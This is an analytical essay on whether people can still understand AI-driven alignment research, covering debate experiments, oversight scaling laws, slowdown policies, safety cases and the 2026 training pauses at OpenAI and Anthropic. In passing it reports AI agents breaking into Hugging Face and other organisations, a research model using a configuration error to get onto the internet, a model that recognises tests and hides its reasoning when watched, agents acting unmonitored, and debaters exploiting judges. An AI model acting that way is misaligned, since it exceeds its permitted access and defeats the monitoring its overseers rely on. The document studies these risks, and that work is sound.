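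A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's other article credits experts.

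Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that is only what people found in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

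The manuscripts can also be hard to understand. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University was similarly harsh about some of the texts, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

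The proofs may be hard to follow mostly because they are badly written, which OpenAI can fix. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the company plans better explanations and citations in future releases and has promised to fund workshops on the results. But better explanations only fix bad writing, and a reader who gives up on a proof can't easily tell whether it is badly written or too hard for people.

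Mathematicians have coped better with smaller releases. In August, OpenAI published ten results in a paper of nearly 250 pages. Scientific American reports that within days, experts had found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. They must have understood the proofs well enough to recognise where the ideas came from, which Lean can't do. OpenAI also says, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that its disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős has already inspired further work. If so, people have understood at least part of the disproof well enough to build on it.

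Ten results are a much smaller workload than 722, and automatic checking works best in mathematics. In alignment, researchers can prove things about a piece of software or a simplified model of training. But nobody knows how to write "this model is honest" in Lean, and people would still have to judge whether real training resembles the simplified model. Carlsmith counts formal methods among the reasons for trusting normal science but considers them less central to experimental alignment research.

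### Letting AIs argue in front of a judge

When no proof is available, people have to weigh arguments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018, in which two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question. They respond to each other over several rounds, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Developers can then reward the winning AI. Its proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone can still recognise it.

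Researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for its answer and the judge asks it questions. Consultancy is closer to what happens when a researcher reads an agent's report and asks for clarification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that this comparison can force the consultant to defend an answer it would never have given, so the comparison may be unfair.

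In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge statements about topics outside their expertise, including supersonic aircraft and artificial "mirror" life. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then chose again.

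| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Debate changed people's minds in the right direction, and consultancy did not. But 58% is a modest result when guessing would give 50%. The debate group also happened to start with more wrong answers to correct. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with groups this small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

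The votes did better, although they reuse many of the same judgements. Group discussion after the debate did not help. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. A developer could act on the confident verdicts but would still need to investigate the others, which are the majority.

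Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A developer that replaced its human judges with weaker AIs to save time could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

The way a debate is run also affects who wins. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports a significant advantage for the debater who speaks second. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both sides argue at once. Their debaters had three turns of at most 100 words, which is enough for a question about supersonic aircraft but not for a dispute over a training method.

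Carro and colleagues' AI judges ranged from small open models to much stronger commercial ones, so the gap in ability between debaters and judge varied. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had already estimated how the success of oversight depends on the size of that gap, using AI models only. They had a "guard" oversee an opponent in four games and rated the players on the Elo scale from chess:

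probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating)/400))

On this scale, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. The team gave every model one rating for general ability and others for its skill in each game, then estimated how the skills change with general ability. From this they calculated how often oversight would succeed with a gap of 400 points in general ability:

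| Game | What the guard must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy in the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses at random would still be right in 50% of debates. The estimates already assume the best chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to work, so a chain of five independent checks that each work 90% of the time works only 59% of the time.

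One encouraging result was that, in debates on most of the question sets, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Improving the judge therefore helps, although people can't improve as quickly as models do. Engels and colleagues used early 2025 models that they had instructed to deceive, so we can infer little from the exact percentages about human researchers and current AI.

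Debate may be more useful for training AI than for informing people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate training with ordinary training on AI feedback and found that debate led to less exploitation of flawed rewards. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence of its kind, but they also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

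Besides correlated evidence, Bowkis and colleagues see another obstacle to an overall safety assessment. Debate can break a hard question into smaller ones, but some of those will still be matters of judgement. For example, two AIs might narrow their dispute to how much researchers can learn about the next large model from an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned one. Human experts disagree about that too. The debate still helps if the narrower question is easier than the original, but Bowkis and colleagues consider how often that happens in alignment an open question.

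### Knowing that a method works and knowing why

A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. The grandmaster who admired AlphaZero's bishop move could explain why it was good, but he had no proof that it was the best move. The judge of a debate gets a verdict and some of the reasons for it, with no guarantee that either is right.

Knowing that something works is enough for some decisions, such as whether to keep an agent's fix for a crashing program. Doctors have successfully used many drugs before anyone knew how they worked. They could do this because the patients in a trial resemble the patients who take the drug later.

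The situations in which alignment researchers test a method often don't resemble the ones in which it will be used. Suppose a training method makes a model lie less on 20 different tests. The developer wants to use it on its next model, which will be more capable and will work in situations that no test covered. The method may work again if it removes whatever made the model lie. But if it only teaches models to recognise tests, a more capable model would probably learn to do that better. The 20 results would be the same in either case, so the developer needs an explanation of why the method works to know which outcome to expect.

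The less directly evidence bears on a decision, the more people need to understand the research behind it. Evidence is least direct in an overall safety assessment, where people use tests on today's systems to judge a stronger one. A formal proof could replace that understanding only if it covered the new system and the situations where people would use it.

People may be able to check an AI's explanation of a method without following all of it. They could ask the AI to use the explanation to predict how the method will do on a test nobody has run yet. If the predictions are precise and keep coming true, the explanation is probably on the right track, because a false one would have to fit the results by luck or by being nearly right. But two explanations can make the same predictions for every test people can safely run and different predictions about a superhuman model, and more tests of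 that kind won't show which explanation is right.

### Which subjects stay legible

Carlsmith doubts that AI help can always enable people to evaluate AI research. He imagines a huge team of average online workers trying to evaluate new research in string theory. Even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AIs debate the difficult points, they would struggle to judge it. Human string theorists might have the same trouble judging superhuman string theory. Bowkis and colleagues expect that aligning superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow.

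The chess experiment shows that AI work doesn't become too hard for people to follow in every subject at once. AlphaZero plays far beyond human level, yet grandmasters could still follow some of its best ideas because the consequences appear on the board within a few moves. Subjects seem likely to stay understandable for longer when people can break a claim into steps and test them quickly. A long proof in Lean partly meets this condition, since a computer can test every step, but people may never see the idea behind the steps. A forecast of how a society of AI systems will develop over 20 years doesn't meet it at all.

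Some questions in alignment research are easier for people to judge than others. People will be able to see whether a model gives fewer false answers on a fixed test, however advanced the training methods become. They will find it harder to judge whether the test measures honesty, and hardest to judge whether a thousand such results show that a new kind of AI is safe to use. The tools for making research easier to follow work best on the easiest questions, where people need the least help.

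Developers have some choice about what they need to understand. Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that a second AI couldn't learn, and a developer could similarly use only safety techniques that independent researchers can explain and whose results they can predict. If one technique in ten passed, agents would have to produce ten times as many, which is affordable when an agent costs a few dollars an hour. Human time would be the main constraint, so an AI would have to do most of the sorting. The approach would fail if none of the techniques that people can understand worked on a superhuman system. More agents wouldn't help then, and more time would help only if people used it to find a technique they could understand.

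## How much slowing would be needed

Developers could give people more time to understand alignment research by slowing AI down, though some ways of doing this would hardly help. None of them requires switching off the AI that people already use. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful AI tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today.

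### Four ways to slow down

The most drastic way to slow down is to stop training more capable models. Capabilities research would then produce nothing new for people to understand, and they could work through the backlog. Agents running on existing models could continue alignment research, but they could still produce results faster than people can follow them.

People would also be studying models that may lack the faults they most need to know about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone well or to act on their own. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and considers today's models far more informative. Pachocki adds that alignment has usually advanced together with capability. For example, nobody could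 monitor a model's written reasoning until models reasoned in writing.

A second policy is to cap the rate of capability gains. At Anthropic, where METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, a cap at the old rate would halve it. The cap would require a measure of capability that developers can't game. Limiting computing power is easier to enforce, but it may not reduce what people have to understand. Suppose that every year, better algorithms make training three times as efficient and developers use 4.5 times as much computing power. If governments froze computing power, five years of progress would take about twelve. But people would have more time to understand each new algorithm only if the freeze also slowed the experiments that produce new algorithms.

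Developers could also move computing power from capabilities to safety. Suppose a company splits its research computing power 80 to 20 in favour of capabilities, then changes to an even split. If output is proportional to computing power, capabilities research slows to five eighths of its old pace and safety research speeds up to two and a half times its old pace. The company reaches the next dangerous level of capability later and with more safety results, but its people have more safety research to understand each month. To help them keep up, the company would have to use some of the extra computing power to explain and replicate results.

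Moving staff to alignment research adds people who can do some of the work of understanding it. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities teams to safety, alignment and oversight projects and plans to move more than 100 others.

The fourth policy is to wait at a chosen level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed". A sensible point to wait would be when AI is good enough to help with alignment research but too weak to do irreversible harm. Spreading a one-year delay evenly over six generations of models would give people two extra months with each, while saving it for the last generation before the dangerous one would give them an extra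 year with the most informative model. However, the developer would have to recognise that generation when it arrived, which is harder if a model behaves differently during tests.

### Five years of research in calendar time

The simple speed-up model can show how much time people would need. If a tenth of the time in five years of research at the pre-AI pace went into understanding the results, that would be six months of understanding and 54 months of everything else.

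If AI does all the work fifty times as fast, including the understanding, the five years shrink to about five weeks. If people do the understanding at their old speed, that part still takes six months. The other 54 months shrink to about one, so the total is about seven months.

| Speed of AI | AI does everything | People understand everything at their old speed | People understand everything five times as fast |
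|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 6 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 50× | 5 weeks | 7 months | 10 weeks |
| 500× | 4 days | 6 months | 6 weeks |

The slowing adds between five and six months of calendar time in every row, even though the ratios in the third column get large. A developer whose AI works fifty times as fast would have to go about six times slower than it could, and at 500 times it would have to go about fifty times slower. Setting aside a certain amount of human time for each step of progress therefore makes more sense than slowing research by a fixed ratio, which would have to change whenever AI got faster.

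The result depends heavily on the share of research time spent on understanding, which nobody has measured. If that share is 30% rather than 10%, and AI does the rest of the work fifty times as fast, the five years of research take about 19 months.

The model also makes the task look easier than it is in several ways:

- It treats research as a pile of separate results, but an overall safety assessment also depends on the connections between them.
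- It assumes that new ideas are no harder to understand than old ones.
- It squeezes five years' worth of reading into six months. Before AI, researchers spread that reading over five years, which left time for doubts to surface and for somebody to try a method and find that it didn't work.
- Some faults appear only after months of use. If five years of progress contain five generations of models and each needs three months in use, that takes 15 months however fast people read.

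Other simplifications raise the estimate. A fiftyfold speed-up is far above anything measured so far, and people can ignore work that has no bearing on safety. If they need to understand only a fifth of the results, the six months fall to about five weeks.

### What should set the pace

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who together proposed debate in 2018, all now want to slow AI development. They disagree with each other, and with Pachocki, about what should determine how much to slow it.

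Pachocki gives the most general rule: "Scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety." He wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory conditions for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The rule has the advantage of adjusting to what researchers find, because if a technique fails, development slows until somebody has a better one.

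But confidence doesn't require understanding. A developer could become confident because its monitors find nothing wrong, or because its agents have written ten reassuring papers that all depend on one false assumption. Pachocki wants to keep people involved in improving AI, but as a goal rather than a test that a developer has to pass. He also sees a downside to going slowly. The best argument he knows for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI, including in cybersecurity.

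Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

Whether an extra year or two is enough for people to understand the research depends on how much of the original time understanding takes. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases Christiano as saying that ten years of AI progress could happen in one. If AI works ten times as fast and understanding takes a tenth of the original time, people who insist on understanding everything need about 23 months to cover those ten years. That is 11 months more than AI would need alone, so Amodei's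 extra year would just be enough. If understanding takes three tenths of the time, they need an extra 32 months, and even two years would be too short.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a competent authority could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. NTV reports that narrow exceptions would allow safety and alignment testing.

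The waiting period comes closest to addressing the problem of human understanding directly. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor, but also wants it to help people stay active in AI development. If training a new model takes 30 days, a company could train about twelve successive models a year without a wait. A 60-day wait each time would reduce this to about four, and a 90-day wait to about three. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would still allow about eight.

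The period ends after a set number of days, even if nobody has understood the new model or the research behind it. Meanwhile, older models can keep working on capabilities, so each new generation might be a bigger step than before. Anthropic attached a better condition to another measure, which postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. NTV says the company will extend the delay if it hasn't reached the security and alignment it wants by January 2027.

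Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow or stop later, when it matters most. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, though he speaks only for himself. In the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, which he and Wiblin republished, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and easily as they could.

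Christiano expects that slowing down in the middle of a rapid intelligence explosion would have large downsides, which is a reason not to leave all the slowing until then. In comments that thezvi quotes, he says that if a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, the model or the techniques for building it might well leak or be stolen. Pausing at a chosen capability level gives people time only if nobody else can take the model and continue developing it.

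Christiano doubts that human understanding will last, and he doesn't use it as his test. He predicted in October that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI to review AI (BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*). Even someone who did insist on human understanding would need his condition to be met, because a researcher who finds a fault in a safety technique achieves little if the company would lose too much by dropping it.

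Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, also wants governments to slow AI now. His reason, given in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, is that everything researchers know about alignment comes from models that are below human level in important ways. He expects a "phase shift" when models pass that level, and nobody knows whether they will still behave well after it.

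He gives an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, and it did so fairly well. But when they then trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. The team could see and correct the fault, which may not be possible with a superhuman model.

If Irving is right, spending time on more tests of the same kind won't be enough. He has co-founded a research organisation, Resolution, that uses mathematics and small experiments to reproduce the problems that arise above human level. A useful result might show that one family of training methods works while another runs into a particular obstacle. This is closer to human understanding than the other proposals, because such a theory would explain why a method works. But the theory may not arrive in time, or at all. BetaKit reports that Christiano,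 who leads a group working on theoretical approaches to alignment, puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

Irving suggests that during a temporary pause, developers could also use safer methods that make AI two to ten times slower. This might not delay the research overall if the slower AI were easier to understand. In the table, an AI that works fifty times as fast needs seven months for five years of research when people understand the results at their old speed. An AI that is five times slower, but whose work people understand five times as fast, needs slightly less time. A developer that skipped understanding the results would have no reason to choose the slower AI.

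Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki, Clark and others, writing in a personal capacity, propose direct limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Infocom reports that they combine these limits with specific safety requirements and with monitoring of high-stakes experiments, which somebody would have the power to stop. They name the loss of human oversight as one of three main dangers of automated research. Companies would have to report how much of their research is automated, how fast they are progressing, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Reports on those decisions could give a rough warning that people are giving up critical engagement. A regulator could tighten the limit on capability growth whenever AI systems made more of the decisions.

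In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, the leading company slows down. It shelves a misaligned model, goes back to an older one and trains successors whose written reasoning people can read. This gives people some insight into what the AI is thinking, but they still depend on AI for the research, and superintelligence follows within months.

Kokotajlo has since proposed a much longer slowdown. Even so, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a world in which only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s and change feels faster than ever before. Even a slowdown that is very long by the standards of an intelligence explosion can leave people struggling to follow events.

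### Letting people's understanding decide

None of these proposals makes development wait until people understand the techniques that safety depends on. A developer or regulator could add that condition in at least two ways.

One is to require a safety case before training continues. Safety-critical industries have long used these structured arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Pachocki wants researchers to build up such cases step by step for more capable AIs. Combined with his idea of mandatory conditions for continued development, the procedure might go like this:

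1. Before training a model beyond a set level of capability, the developer claims that the model will be safe for a stated use, such as running experiments inside the company.
2. The developer divides this into smaller claims, for instance that the model won't be scheming and that monitors would catch it if it were, and gives evidence for each.
3. Reviewers from outside the company look for faults in the argument.
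4. Training continues only if they find no serious ones.

The pace then depends on how fast people can check the argument. If each argument takes three months to check, the developer can take only four steps a year, no matter how fast its agents work. To go faster, it has to make its arguments easier to check, so it has a commercial reason to produce work that people can understand. A fixed waiting period doesn't give it that reason.

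Such a rule would also block a release when nobody can tell whether the model is safe. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If OpenAI had needed a successful safety case, the testers' answer would have been enough to stop the release.

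A safety case doesn't guarantee human understanding, because one AI could write it and another could approve it. To prevent this, the rule would have to require that named reviewers can explain every argument the conclusion depends on, much as Clymer and colleagues propose for a company's own staff. The reviewers would still face the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, since a safety case for a model that doesn't exist yet depends on judgements that people tend to get wrong. A company can also follow the letter of a rule without following its spirit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks a reluctant company could game mandatory risk reports fairly easily.

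The other way is to put independent evaluators inside the company, with nearly the same access as employees, so they could see whether its staff understand what they are doing. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that these evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would assess, among other things, whether current alignment techniques are likely to keep working on more capable models. They could use the company's infrastructure and documents, interview its staff and send out questionnaires.

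Evaluators could usefully ask staff whether they expect a technique to keep working for another three, six and twelve months. Suppose 20 researchers rely on a method for detecting deception. Eighteen expect it to still work in three months, eleven in six months and four in a year. The developer could then continue for three months, but would need a better method, or better evidence for this one, before going further. After three months, the evaluators could check whether the 18 were right and decide how much to trust the researchers' next forecasts.

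Months are a poor unit when progress is speeding up. If models improve twice as fast, six months bring as much change as a year did before, so evaluators should also ask how much more capable models can become before the technique stops working. Staff may also have a financial reason to sound confident, because Anthropic went public in November 2026 and employees who own shares would lose money if a delay hurt the company. Anonymous questionnaires would help a little.

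Researchers can answer confidently without understanding the technique. To check their understanding, evaluators could ask them to predict the result of a new test, as people might do to check an AI's explanation. Researchers who can only repeat what an agent told them should predict no better than the agent, and might do worse.

Early experience shows that embedded evaluators are still far from being able to do all this. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Like the people they were supposed to check, the investigators had too much material to analyze themselves. Charnock and colleagues note that they had to leave much of the analysis to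 AI agents that were often unreliable, and that they couldn't query the model involved.

Evaluators' access has since become more regular. Six METR researchers have been working with Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi says the companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Six people can question staff and inspect the most important evidence, but they can't understand a whole company's research on everyone's behalf.

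### If no pace is slow enough

All of this assumes that people can understand the research if they have enough time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, deny this. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI would keep improving even in slow scenarios, and that people can't improve themselves indefinitely to keep up. More and more power would pass to AI systems until some of them could take the planet's resources for themselves. In their view, slowing down would only delay this outcome, unless those AIs happened to care deeply about people.

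If people need three months to understand the research behind the next generation of AI, and each later generation takes twice as long as the one before, then understanding five generations would take nearly eight years and understanding ten would take about 256. If some of the ideas are too hard for people to understand, no amount of time would be enough.

Those who favour slowing can answer that people don't have to keep up forever. Amodei wants to slow down for what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", and Irving is most concerned about the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. If people could follow the research for five more generations and then had AI systems they could justifiably trust with the rest, eight years would be enough. This works only if people can judge whether the AI deserves their trust when they can no longer follow the research, and Yudkowsky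 and Soares would doubt that they can.

Another answer is that people may only need to understand the rules under which AI systems work, and not everything the systems do. In his interview with Reed, Irving uses the example of Lyndon Johnson, who could decide when to hold a vote as US Senate majority leader. Johnson watched from the chamber until enough of his opponents had left, then called the vote and won. If a rival of equal skill had pointed out the trick, the other senators could have seen that it was cheating without having Johnson's talent, and they would have changed the rule.

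Irving hopes to design the training of AI systems in a similar way, so that equally capable systems expose each other's tricks. The example only partly supports him, because anyone can understand Johnson's trick once somebody describes it, while a superhuman AI might use tricks that remain obscure even after another AI has explained them. The approach also depends on the rival exposing the trick, and two copies of a misaligned model might cooperate instead.

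Irving thinks people will eventually be able to catch up with AI by uploading themselves into computers and improving their own minds until they are superintelligent. But he expects aligned superintelligence to develop this technology, so it can't help people align the first superintelligence.

Some politicians accept that people can't keep up, and conclude that slowing isn't enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, responded to Amodei's plan by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). In effect, this is the policy of waiting at a chosen level with no end date. People would have all the time they needed to understand the AI below the limit, but they would still have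 to decide where to set it, and a model like Astra that recognises tests could make that decision unreliable.

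## Whether developers and governments can slow down

A speed limit works only if companies accept it or governments enforce it. In 2026 the leading AI companies called for a slower pace and paused parts of their own work several times, but kept releasing stronger models.

### What waiting costs

In a short 2023 talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed putting AI systems on a "leash", so that they would have to ask a person for approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay", even if the AI had to teach them the background and then quiz them. Schulman called the idea deeply flawed and expected a lot of pressure to get rid of it because it would slow things down.

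The pressure Schulman described for AI-run companies is the same in AI research. Rodriguez (2026) explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So even if every company agrees that a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to go first. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But if a competitor's AI could do all of the research, thousands of copies might do several months' worth of research in that time.

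How long a developer can wait without falling behind depends on its lead. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The speed-up model from earlier gives a rough idea of what such a lead can buy. Suppose a developer has AI that works fifty times as fast as people, and a rival gets the same AI three months later. The developer's people insist on understanding everything, which takes a tenth of the original time, so its research goes 8.5 times as fast as before AI. The rival doesn't wait and goes fifty times as fast. If the rival draws level after t months:

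8.5t = 50(t − 3), so t ≈ 3.6

By then the developer has done research that would have taken about two and a half years at the old pace. At the doubled speed METR estimates for Anthropic today, the equation becomes 2t = 2.25(t − 3), and the lead allows 27 months of careful work, compared with under four months once AI reaches the faster speed.

If all the American developers waited together, the nearest rival that didn't would be 6 to 12 months behind, and the developers could understand five to ten years' worth of research before it caught up. This assumes that the rival has as much computing power as they do and can't steal their models. Still, it shows why the companies would rather slow down together than alone.

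### Rules that give way to competition

Both leading companies' safety rules take competition into account. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's AI development to safeguards, previously included a pledge to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes commercial sense, but it removes the pledge when it is most useful, because a company is most tempted to skip its checks in a close race.

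In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals will never stop. That seems too cynical about what Anthropic would do voluntarily, since it delayed a model in November without waiting for anyone else, but its policy did not require that delay.

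### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Company and month | What led to it | What stopped | For how long | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its next model looked dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Security and monitoring |
| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Removing risky runs |
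| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Containment |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | No end date announced | Not a training pause |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

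The August pause at OpenAI affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had hacked four services besides Hugging Face. The company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

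OpenAI spent most of that time hardening its research systems and extending its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring uses small programs to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This lets OpenAI monitor far more activity, but its staff do not have to understand any more of the research.

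Only the hold on the largest planned training run had a purpose closer to alignment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI wanted to assess the model's behaviour in smaller runs and gather "more evidence of alignment" first. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. Ten days may be enough to run more tests, but is very little time to find out why a training method works.

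In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training for 11 days as a result, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments and how the company used its strongest models to attack them. The models found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

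The new defences may still have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, during a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

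*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can still use an unreleased model for research and other work, so cancelling a release need not slow the loop in which AI speeds up research.

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The measures stopped some dangerous experiments while the rest of Anthropic's research continued.

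### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay from November to January comes closest to giving alignment research more time. Besides moving staff to safety work, the company trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, but they could also produce more techniques for people to understand. Anthropic says it wants the delay to improve alignment, but it hasn't said that its researchers must understand the methods before training starts.

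Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches, though otherwise scathing, concludes from this that Anthropic did delay something.

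Customers noticed little of the delay, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Investors didn't seem to mind it either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although they also joined a stock index that day, which forces some funds to buy them.

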